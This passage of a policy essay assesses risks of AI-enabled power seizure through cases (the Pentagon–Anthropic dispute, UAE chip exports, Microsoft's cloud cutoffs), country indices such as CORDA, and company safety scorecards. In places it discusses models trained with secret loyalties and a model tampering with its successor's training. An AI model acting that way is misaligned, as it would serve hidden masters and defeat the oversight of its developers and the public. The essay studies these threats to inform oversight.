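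For now, the Pentagon has won the dispute over whom it buys from, but it has not obtained Claude without the two limits. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and the company was valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. A smaller supplier facing the same designation would have had a much stronger reason to give in.

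### A check on the government or a private veto

In Forethought's simplest threat model, a head of state equips the armed forces with AI that obeys him, and suppliers are among the few who could object beforehand. Anthropic's limits apply to two things such a leader would want: weapons that need no soldiers and the means to watch his opponents. The Pentagon's alternative, "all lawful uses", offers less protection than it may appear to, because the government's own lawyers first judge what is lawful, and courts may not review that judgment until much later, if at all.

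The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass laws on surveillance, but no voter chose Anthropic's executives. If a company may decide which lawful military tasks its product performs, a future company with worse motives may do so too. Another objection is practical. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone for permission in real time to exceed one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. But a commander who must call a supplier for an exception during a battle has a problem even if the supplier means well.

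The government also needs some power to exclude suppliers for its own protection, because the training that makes a model openly refuse a task could instead give it a secret loyalty. Henderson's narrower reading of the statute would still cover a secret loyalty, since that is a form of deception. The majority's broader reading adds suppliers whom the government suspects of deception but cannot prove it, which would be valuable against a disloyal chief executive. But it also adds suppliers who openly restrict their products, so it lets a president exclude companies that refuse to help him.

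Competition among AI developers leaves any one firm with little power over a government, including the power to stop it by refusing to supply it. Hours after the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. If five developers could each do the job, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Rival developers can audit each other, as Forethought argues, but having more suppliers also makes it more likely that at least one will agree to a president's demands.

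The best answer to both worries may be for Congress to write such limits into law. The limits would then bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and no company would have a private veto. But enforcing them would depend on the checks on the president that V-Dem's experts saw weaken in 2025.

A country score would have recorded little of the dispute, because the government, the company and the courts were all American. V-Dem's experts might raise their rating of judicial constraints because of Lin's ruling, or lower it because of the later one, but neither change would show that the armed forces had stopped buying from a supplier that refused to help with domestic surveillance. Counts of compute would not change, since no chips moved. The remaining suppliers' contracts would be better evidence of how easily a president could use military AI against Americans.

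### Data centres in Abu Dhabi

The parties in the Emirati case are in different countries, and most have cooperated. The UAE and the United States are developing a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, a data-centre cluster that G42, the UAE's main AI company, is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. EnterpriseAM, a regional business publication, also lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first advanced chips arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). Washington had approved their export on condition that the UAE protect them, and the newspaper says the two countries jointly oversee the safeguards.

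Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the company that builds the data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. He is also the country's national-security adviser and the president's brother. He therefore holds both official and corporate power, which many of Forethought's scenarios treat as separate.

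In July 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), published a rule giving the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment". The bureau moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE had previously shared a group with China and Yemen, and the bureau would now treat it like European countries, South Korea and India. The Hindustan Times links the change to Emirati help in the American war with Iran, including dozens of airstrikes.

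These groups are a cross-national classification with practical consequences, and in this case the bureau did not trust its own categories. Membership of A:5 would usually let any company in a country receive advanced AI chips without a licence. For the UAE, the bureau kept the licence requirement and exempted a list of named buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* gives the list:

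- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE must apply for approval or for a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an entity-specific framework. In effect, the regulator responsible for restricting AI chip exports judged the country too broad a unit and assessed individual buyers within it.

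G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval case by case if they have not become "U.S. companies" by the deadline. The deadline is slightly uncertain. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives 6 April 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule that gives 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule was published on 14 July.

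A larger uncertainty is what counts as a US company. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that the rule does not specify whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders to qualify. The Wall Street Journal reports that Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. If that happened, a count of compute by the operator's nationality would list G42's machines as American instead of Emirati, even though their location and staff had not changed.

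### The chain of control, link by link

The table below traces the chain for Stargate UAE. The entries on what each party could do are inferences from its position, and contracts may limit or extend those powers.

| Link | Who holds it | What they could do | Government with authority over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Withhold spare parts and newer chips | United States |
| Export approval | Bureau of Industry and Security | End or narrow the approvals | It is part of the US government |
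| Buildings and power | G42 | Cut the electricity, enter the site | UAE |
| Territory | Emirati government | Seize the site or order it to close | It is the host government |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Close accounts, stop the machines remotely | United States, and the UAE for staff on site |
| Model | OpenAI | Retrain, replace or withdraw it | United States |
| Use | Customers | Choose the tasks, within OpenAI's terms | Their own governments |

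Both governments could shut the cluster down, but neither could easily run it alone. If Emirati officials took over the site, they would have the chips and the power supply, but OpenAI could stop sending new models and the bureau could block further chips. The officials would soon lack the staff and updates that make the machines valuable. They might still obtain a copy of a model, because OpenAI has to load a model onto the machines in Abu Dhabi to run it there, but whether they could use the copy would depend on how well OpenAI had encrypted it. The US government could order OpenAI to close an account, but it could not send police into the building without Emirati consent.

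The chain is shorter for machines that G42 or Core42 operates itself. No American operator could close an account, and if the bureau withdrew its approval, the chips already installed would keep running until they needed parts. The chain is shortest for the Emirati armed forces, which can now receive advanced chips without a licence. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no outside company could see or stop what they were doing. A ruler who wanted military AI that obeyed only him, or officers who wanted to overthrow him, would find this arrangement the most useful of the three. It would probably account for few of the country's chips, so it would add little to a national total.

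Ownership is another source of influence. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and EnterpriseAM reports that it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing named no Gulf investor with 5% or more of the company, the threshold for compulsory disclosure. At a valuation of almost $2 trillion, a holding just below that threshold would be worth nearly $100 billion. Such a stake need not give an investor any say over a model, but an executive might hesitate to offend its owner. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* explains that American rules also tied the UAE's chip imports to matching Emirati investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Core42, an Emirati company, operates a data centre in New York state and is expanding it from 18 to 60 megawatts.

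Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The president later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the investment influenced the decisions on chips. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls testified that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives, according to the Hindustan Times article. No public evidence shows that the payment changed the rule. The table lists American export approval as an outside check on G42, but a score for either country would miss that the man who controls G42 has a business tie to the family of the president who supervises that check.

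The war with Iran showed that attacks on data centres can also interrupt AI services. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the damaged zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because the site helped American military intelligence. None of the parties in the table wanted these outages. Missiles give an attacker little control over AI, since they can't redirect a model and don't affect copies elsewhere. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can move its work to data centres abroad more easily than a government that runs its own. Strikes could easily stop a group trying to seize power if it relied on a single local cluster, or a government resisting that group if it did the same.

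The UAE has the chips it wanted, at least until April. The United States has gained investment, an ally's break with Chinese suppliers and the option to withdraw its approval. A ranking by hosted compute would show the UAE's rise but not the conditions attached to it. A democracy index would show almost no effect, because the UAE already scores low and its political institutions did not change. A forecast of coups would include the war but not who can run which workloads in Abu Dhabi.

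The United States now treats several other countries much as it treats the UAE. In November 2026 the bureau extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also required a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rules therefore now depend on where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it remotely.

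### Microsoft in Israel and The Hague

In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

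Smith also said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, out of respect for its privacy. So the company could cut off the service but had only limited knowledge of how the customer was using it, and it acted after journalists had told it where to look. The Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft prevailed in that it enforced its terms, but the surveillance may not have stopped. A score for Israel would have left out the American company and the Dutch data centre, and a score for the Netherlands would have included the machines as Dutch capacity.

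The other case concerns email rather than AI, but a cloud company can disable either service through a customer's account. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of its sanctioned official, and had never stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole.

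Both statements can be true, because disconnecting one person differs from cutting off an institution. Microsoft's account confirms that Khan lost the service but doesn't make clear whether the company or the court carried out the disconnection. Either way, American sanctions affected an international court in the Netherlands without anyone needing physical access to its machines. A country ranking would omit the court because it is not a state.

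### How far these cases can be generalised

A single case can show that a means of control exists. For example, Microsoft disabled services for a foreign military unit, and the Pentagon excluded a leading developer. One case can also disprove a general claim, and Claude Gov is a counterexample to the claim that a developer can always switch off its models. Both inferences hold regardless of how the case was chosen.

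These disputes became public because journalists investigated, a company sued or a government boasted, so they are an unreliable basis for estimating how often such disputes happen. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and agreements reached without objection don't lead to lawsuits. If companies give way quietly in most disputes, the published cases will make them look more independent than they are. The opposite error is also possible, since a company may refuse a request in private and an official may let the matter drop. Estimating a rate would require a list of all requests, including those nobody contested, and no government or company publishes one.

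Every company that used or lost leverage in these cases is American, except G42. American courts publish their records, and newspapers can report on American firms. A dispute between a Chinese developer and the Chinese government would be much less likely to become public, so the lack of a reported case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

The parties also had time and mostly followed legal procedures. Anthropic had three days to answer an ultimatum and then months to argue in court, and Microsoft took about seven weeks to review its Israeli customer. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, and neither process would have finished in that time. A company that refuses a contract clause might also behave differently if soldiers were in its data centre.

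## Country rankings of exposure to AI, and whether they misdirect attention

A cross-national ranking can include countries that case studies miss because no dispute there has become public. In 2026 Coleman Snell, Eilaf Mohamed, Jason Hung and Casimir Wypyski released CORDA, a pilot index that scores 27 countries on their current vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Such backsliding overlaps only partly with AI-enabled power seizure. A president using AI to dismantle the courts would be an example of both, but the index wouldn't cover a company's chief executive with a private drone army.

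### How CORDA turns 117 indicators into one score

Snell and his co-authors start from five "drivers", which are ways AI could push a country towards authoritarian rule:

- Economic inequality. AI replaces workers, and a government that no longer depends on a broad income tax has less reason to keep its citizens content.
- Information environment. Synthetic content becomes hard to recognise, and propagandists can tailor their messages to small groups.
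- Elite defection. A few people accumulate most of the capital, and the usual arrangements among powerful groups break down.
- State capacity. AI develops faster than officials can regulate it, and technology companies exploit the differences between countries' rules.
- Polarization. Social media algorithms amplify outrage and show people mostly what they already believe.

The team collected 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the health of democracy in general, for countries it chose for their geographical and political variety. It put the indicators on a common scale by min-max normalization, which in its usual form is

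s = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is a country's value on an indicator, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries. Where a high value is bad, the scale runs the other way. The team then combined the indicators into a score for each driver and averaged the five drivers. A high score means low vulnerability. Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies.

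A score of this kind depends on which other countries are in the sample. If a 28th country joined with a worse value on some indicator than any of the first 27, the original countries' scores on that indicator would rise even though nothing in them had changed. China's 28.6 is therefore not a probability, and multiplying it by a population would not estimate how many people are at risk.

The team reports that the order hardly changed when it filled gaps, rescaled or weighted the data differently, but did change with the type of average used. With the arithmetic mean, strength in one driver fully makes up for weakness in another, and New Zealand ranks 10th. With the geometric mean, which penalizes imbalance, it falls to 19th because of a relatively weak score on polarization. For example, a hypothetical country scoring 90 on four drivers and 40 on the fifth would rank above one scoring 78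 on all five by the arithmetic mean (80 against 78), but below it by the geometric mean (about 76.5 against 78). Which average is right depends on whether would-be autocrats need only one weak point. Snell and his co-authors chose the arithmetic mean for its simplicity and say they are still undecided.

Polarization was the lowest-scoring of the five drivers for every country in the top two-thirds of the list, but almost never in the bottom third. The team takes this as a sign that polarization is the main structural weakness of democracies. But polarization scores span only 32.3 points, against about 60 for each of the other drivers, and this narrower range alone could produce much of the pattern. If every country scored between 45 and 77 on polarization, it would be the weakest driver for a country with 85 on everything else and the strongest for a country with 30 on everything else. The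 team also found that the polarization indicators are less consistent than those of the other drivers, so they may not all measure the same thing.

When a country has no data for an indicator, CORDA leaves that indicator out of its average. Suppose a government scores 80 on two indicators and 20 on a third, for an average of 60. If it stops publishing data for the third, its average rises to 80. The team capped missing data at 30%, which limits the problem, but authoritarian governments have the most to hide and could gain the most from withholding data.

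### The case for scoring countries

Snell and his co-authors argue that assessments of AI risk usually examine a company's organisation and its models, and so miss how AI affects the institutions of the country that uses it. The same surveillance software is more dangerous in a country where no judge can restrain the police. They also want a warning before the damage occurs, because existing democracy indices record harm that has already happened, and they think AI may make a transition to authoritarian rule harder to reverse. Other rankings in this area measure different things. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), for instance, continues a series that began in 2021 by rating the AI policies and practices of 30 countries on 12 metrics.

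CORDA includes the 88 general indicators so that an authoritarian state scores lower than a democracy with the same AI. This design follows a conversation with Jeba Sania, whose case studies for the Future of Life Institute found that the level of AI capability at which democratic risks appear depends on the type of regime. Fairly weak AI may be enough to create these risks where power is already concentrated. If so, assessing only countries with frontier developers would miss places where an ordinary open-weight model could already help an incumbent. Sania had not published the case studies when the team described them, so readers can't yet check the finding, but it fits what Davidson says about autocrats who have already completed half the steps.

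Three-quarters of the indicators have nothing specifically to do with AI, so CORDA's ranking may be close to that of an ordinary democracy index. If it is, it would add little. The team could test this by comparing its ranking with V-Dem's and explaining why any countries rank differently.

More seriously, CORDA does not score the use of AI inside the executive branch, a gap the team acknowledges. Its driver for state capacity covers only whether regulators can keep up. Snell and his co-authors cite the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter, as well as Forethought, on the danger that AI systems loyal to a head of state could replace officials who would have refused an order. They left this danger out of the scoring because such scenarios rest on strong assumptions about how a government deploys its systems. But this is Forethought's simplest threat model, and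 the one for which the country is the most natural unit. Until a later version covers it, a government could automate its ministries under the president's direct control without lowering its score.

### Two invented examples

More data on each country could fill that gap in CORDA. But any ranking of countries by their own risk, however good its data, may direct attention to the wrong places.

Suppose Country A has 20 million people and a 10% chance of an AI-enabled power seizure in the coming year, while Country B has 100 million people and a 1% chance. A ranking by probability puts A far above B. A ranking by the expected number of people affected also puts A first, with 2 million to B's 1 million.

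Now suppose that B leads the world in AI, and that a seizure there would have a 20% chance of extending to 2 billion people abroad. The expected number for B becomes

0.01 × (100 million + 0.20 × 2 billion) = 5 million

which is two and a half times the number for A. The two countries are equal when the chance of foreign reach is 5%, and above that B comes first. Nothing about B's courts, army or voters has changed.

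The result depends heavily on the 1% risk assigned to B, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If B's risk were 0.5%, the chance of foreign reach would have to exceed 15% for B to rank first. If it were 0.1%, that chance would have to exceed 95%. The right rate for a country like the United States can't be determined from its history, because its long run without a coup attempt would be unsurprising at any of these rates. A reader might also count the harm to people abroad as lighter, because they would keep their own governments in some form. With a 1% risk in B and a 20% chance of foreign reach, B still ranks first as long as each person abroad suffers more than a quarter as much as each person in B.

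An assessor with limited time also needs to know how much work on each country would reduce the expected number of victims. Work that cut A's risk by a quarter would spare 500,000 people in expectation, the same as work that cut B's risk by a tenth. Foreign advisers might find the first easier, since a small country may welcome help with its procurement rules and a superpower probably won't. So even if B is more dangerous, that doesn't mean everyone should work on it.

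The second example concerns risks that countries share. Ten countries each have a 2% chance of a seizure, so a ranking shows them as tied. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of seizures in all ten countries is 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. If the risks all come from a single flaw in one supplier's military AI, the chance is 2%.

The expected number of countries that fall is 0.2 whether the ten countries' risks are independent or come from a shared supplier. The chance that at least one falls is higher when the risks are independent (18% against 2%). But if a seizure happened through the shared supplier, all ten would fall, leaving none of them to impose sanctions or shelter the opposition. Independent risks also call for ten separate prevention efforts, while a good audit of the supplier could protect all ten countries at once.

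Real risks would lie between these extremes, but even a small shared part matters. If only a tenth of each country's risk came from the supplier, the chance that all ten countries fall would still be at least 0.2%.

### What published rankings do to attention

Such a ranking would misdirect attention only if people followed it, and research on other subjects suggests that they often do. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which has sorted countries into tiers since 2001. After a country entered the report, news stories mentioning it together with trafficking became significantly more common, even after adjusting for population, wealth and level of democracy. In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalize trafficking as countries outside it.

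Countries in the worst tier were seven to eight times as likely to do so as countries outside the report. Even those in the best tier were 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely, so being in the report seems to matter as well as the tier. American aid had little effect on its own. Kelley and Simmons caution that their statistics can't definitively establish causality, partly because the State Department chose which countries to include. They found that it chose mainly based on the available information and the scale of trafficking, and saw no sign that it picked countries that were about to change their laws anyway.

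If AI rankings work the same way, most attention will go to the listed countries, especially those near the bottom. CORDA covers 27 countries and omits more than 160 others.

A bad rank also had more effect than a good one in an experiment on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) gave 150 American investment professionals the growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person of an unnamed emerging economy. They told one group that the country ranked 30th and another that it ranked 130th, and gave a third group no rank. The investors then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale. Those told it ranked 130th gave ratings 1.1 points lower than those told it ranked 30th, and about one point lower than those given no rank. The good rank made no significant difference compared with no rank.

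When Doshi and colleagues adjusted for the investors' experience, strategy and similar traits, the gap between the bad rank and no rank shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer clearly significant. Investors making real decisions also have more than four facts to work with, and stock markets have shown no significant reaction to the ranking's yearly publication. The experiment is better evidence that a rank can change a professional's opinion than that it affects much investment.

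By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the World Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 those countries rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. Doshi and colleagues also found that countries with committees gained about one place for each reform and the others about half a place, which suggests that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the rank. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Cooley and Snyder 2015) gives the example of Georgia, which climbed from 112th to 37th in one year by quickly passing laws that the index counted. Georgia did not improve similarly on comparable indices or see a lasting increase in foreign investment. A government that wanted a better score for AI could likewise pass a law on AI ethics while buying police systems that only the president controlled.

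Cooley and Snyder, who also edited the book *Ranking the World*, come closest to asking whether the country is the right unit to assess. They argue that ratings of single countries often ignore the foreign actors who make local misconduct possible. China's place in a well-known corruption index, for instance, reveals little about the Western companies that help pay bribes, the offshore vehicles that hide the money or the countries that sell residence permits to officials who flee. They also complain that composite scores don't show who is responsible for the result. Both criticisms apply to AI, as in the case of the colonels who rent a foreign developer's model.

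A ranking can also affect what it measures. *The Power and Influence of Rating Agencies with Insights into Their Misuse* (Basu and Sun, 2022) models a rating as a focal point, something people coordinate on because they expect others to do the same. If investors go where they expect other investors to go, a country with a good rating attracts business and the rating looks correct in retrospect. Something similar could happen if developers used a ranking to decide which governments get defensive AI first. A government with a poor score would wait longer and its systems would stay easier to hack. It would then be the easier target for plotters that its score implied, even if the score had been wrong at first.

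None of these studies measured whether attention to ranked countries reduced attention to anything else. More newspaper stories about trafficking in Honduras need not mean fewer about the companies that profit from it. A trade-off is more plausible among the few researchers who work on AI-enabled power seizures, because someone who spends a year filling in indicators for 27 countries can't spend that year studying an AI developer. The evidence that rankings shift attention is fairly good, but the claim that they shift it away from the right places still rests mostly on argument.

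CORDA would rightly direct readers' attention to China, which is one of the two leading countries in AI and is at the bottom of the list. But China is there because of its domestic institutions, so readers would learn that its rulers face few checks but nothing about what they could do abroad. Whether an index would also direct attention to the United States depends on the date of its data, because one built on data from before 2025 would have missed the fall in the American V-Dem score that Nord and colleagues recorded.

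### What a ranking adds

Rankings make it harder to overlook a country. An assessor who began with frontier developers would study the United States and China and might never reach Country A, which has 20 million people and where a seizure is ten times as likely as in B. Coup forecasters have found high risks in countries such as Burundi, which seldom come up in discussions of AI. If weak AI is enough to seize power where checks are weak, the first seizures may happen in these countries. Using the same indicators for every country also gives some protection against the national bias that Singer described.

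A ranking that measures risk badly can still be useful for putting pressure on governments. Kelley and Simmons accept that the tiers in the State Department's human trafficking reports are "hardly scientific". Yet the share of countries that had made trafficking a crime rose from under 10% when the reports began to about 70% by the time Kelley and Simmons wrote. The United Nations adopted a treaty on trafficking in the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to the reports. A published list of governments that forbid AI systems from obeying illegal orders might have a similar effect.

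This pressure is probably weakest on repressive governments, where it would matter most. In the trafficking data, they were more likely to get a bad grade and less likely to change their laws. China's foreign ministry questioned the corruption index's objectivity when the country fell from 80th to 100th in 2014. A government that dismisses its corruption score is unlikely to give up loyal AI because of a poor mark in a pilot index.

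### Whether a cross-border indicator repairs the ranking

The obvious answer to the charge that country rankings misdirect attention is to add an indicator of cross-border dependence, such as the share of a country's AI that runs on foreign-operated machines or the share of its military systems that comes from foreign suppliers. Denmark's score would then reflect its exposure to a seizure of power in Washington as well as its excellent institutions.

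An indicator of independence from foreign AI would be easy to add, but averaging would leave it with little influence. It could change a country's score by less than a point as one of 118 equally weighted indicators, or by up to 17 points as a sixth driver. If Denmark scored 20 on it and China 90, adding it as a sixth driver would lower Denmark's total from 86.2 to about 75 and raise China's from 28.6 to about 39.

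The adjustment for Denmark is reasonable, but China now looks safer because it makes its own AI, even though that capacity would make a seizure there dangerous to other countries. The United States would also look safer, since American companies own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. In the first worked example, B would score very well for independence. An indicator of dependence shows who is exposed to B but doesn't measure the danger B poses. That would require a second indicator, of how much other countries depend on B.

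It is also unclear whether dependence on foreign AI should raise or lower a country's score. Renting AI from an American company exposes a country to a seizure in the United States, but it also lets an outsider interrupt local plotters. Builders of a composite index must decide in advance whether a higher value on each indicator is good or bad, and here the answer depends on whether the plotters are at home or abroad.

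Foreign reach also multiplies the other risks, whereas an average adds them. In the formula for Country B, the 2 billion people abroad matter only to the extent that a seizure in B is likely. Cooley and Snyder make the general point that such factors interact, so careful weighting can't fix the problem. A geometric mean does multiply, but it multiplies a country's dependence by the scores for its own courts and schools. The relevant factor is the chance of a seizure in the particular country it depends on, or of a flaw in the particular supplier.

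The second worked example is also a problem for the indicator. Ten countries that each get 80% of their military AI from abroad would get the same score whether they bought it from ten suppliers or from one. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to publish the suppliers' names. The necessary data are also incomplete, and many operators in Richardson and colleagues' dataset are unidentified.

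A better repair would keep the different risks in separate columns. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Technical Procedures Guide* takes this approach to democracy, describing data on several attributes for 174 countries and deliberately offering no single index. International IDEA also publishes estimates of uncertainty with its scores, as its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) explains. The table below keeps the risks separate for the invented countries and adds Country C, a democracy of 10 million people. It assumes that a seizure in B could reach both A and C.

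| Country | Yearly chance of a seizure at home | Yearly chance that a seizure in B reaches it | Expected number affected by a seizure that starts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.2% | 2 million |
| B | 1% | Not applicable | 5 million |
| C | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10,000 |

The countries rank differently in each column. A ranks first for danger to its own citizens and B for danger to the world. C looks safe in every column, but two-thirds of its risk comes from B, so its government might protect its citizens better by pressing for audits in B than by improving its own courts. It could not learn this from any single score. The middle column, the purest form of the cross-border indicator, does not separate A from C because they are equally exposed to B.

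The separate columns would correct most of the misdirection in the first example, if someone could estimate the figures. A list of shared suppliers would deal with the second example. But the table would still have one row for B, and its 1% combines the chance that the president seizes power with the chance that the head of an AI company does. The government of C would need to know how much of the risk comes from each before deciding what to ask B's developers to disclose.

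## Assessments of a few leading states and firms

A government deciding what to ask a foreign developer could start with existing company assessments. These were designed mainly to address accidents, misuse by customers and the loss of human control over AI, so they cover power seizure only in places.

### What company scorecards measure

The best-known assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, updates about twice a year. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average of the six domain grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

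| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

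Every company that answered the survey ranks above every company that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more information. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the method doesn't suit a developer whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

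Several indicators are relevant to a power seizure. One is whether a company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit. Three concern whistleblowers, who matter because employees might be the first to notice an executive's private project. A new indicator covers military use. Another covers how companies monitor and control models they use internally, but it is aimed at models that have gone wrong rather than people who misuse them.

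None of the Future of Life Institute's indicators covers secret loyalties or who can order a change to a model. The closest one covers whether developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, which would at least give an auditor something to compare a model with. The institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms that its grades for current harms don't cover.

Even a failing grade in governance would have a limited effect on a company's overall score. If Anthropic's governance grade fell from B to F, its total would drop by about half a point, to 2.16, and it would still rank second, behind OpenAI. The domain grades and the experts' comments are therefore more useful than the overall score for assessing the risk of a power seizure. For example, the panel wants OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it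 unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, examines in more detail who decides what. It scores the frameworks in which 12 companies promise to manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

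Under OpenAI's framework, leaders can act without the advisory group, but the board can reverse their decisions. Under Anthropic's, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions. Staff can report breaches to this officer anonymously, and reports about the officer can go to the board. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These facts help in assessing an executive's freedom of action. But the published results contain little information about who can decide whose interests a model will serve, which is a separate decision from approving its release.

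Two of the better scores show why a good safety practice is not always a good defence against a power seizure. Meta got 75% for the way its framework ties security to capability, including a rule that only "a small number of experts" may use its most dangerous models. The rule makes theft harder, but it also creates exclusive access unless somebody can check what the experts are doing. G42 scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic, largely because it has a risk committee and commits to yearly external audits. That score does not account for the UAE's national-security adviser controlling the company. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

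The frameworks typically cover two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already identified, so power seizure may stay off the list. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a developer can't violate commitments on power seizure if its framework contains none.

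Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's capabilities, limits and test results. Stelling and colleagues left them out because each describes one model at one moment and the cards vary in detail. A system card could report a search for secret loyalties, but developers usually publish the card when they release the model, and an executive might have been using the model for months by then.

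### Outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss risks from a model's use inside the company, where it might tamper with its successor's training. Such tests would also miss a loyalty that an executive had planted several model generations earlier.

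In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators at Anthropic much the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Both companies then signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or to whom they would report.

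Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should serve as its embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

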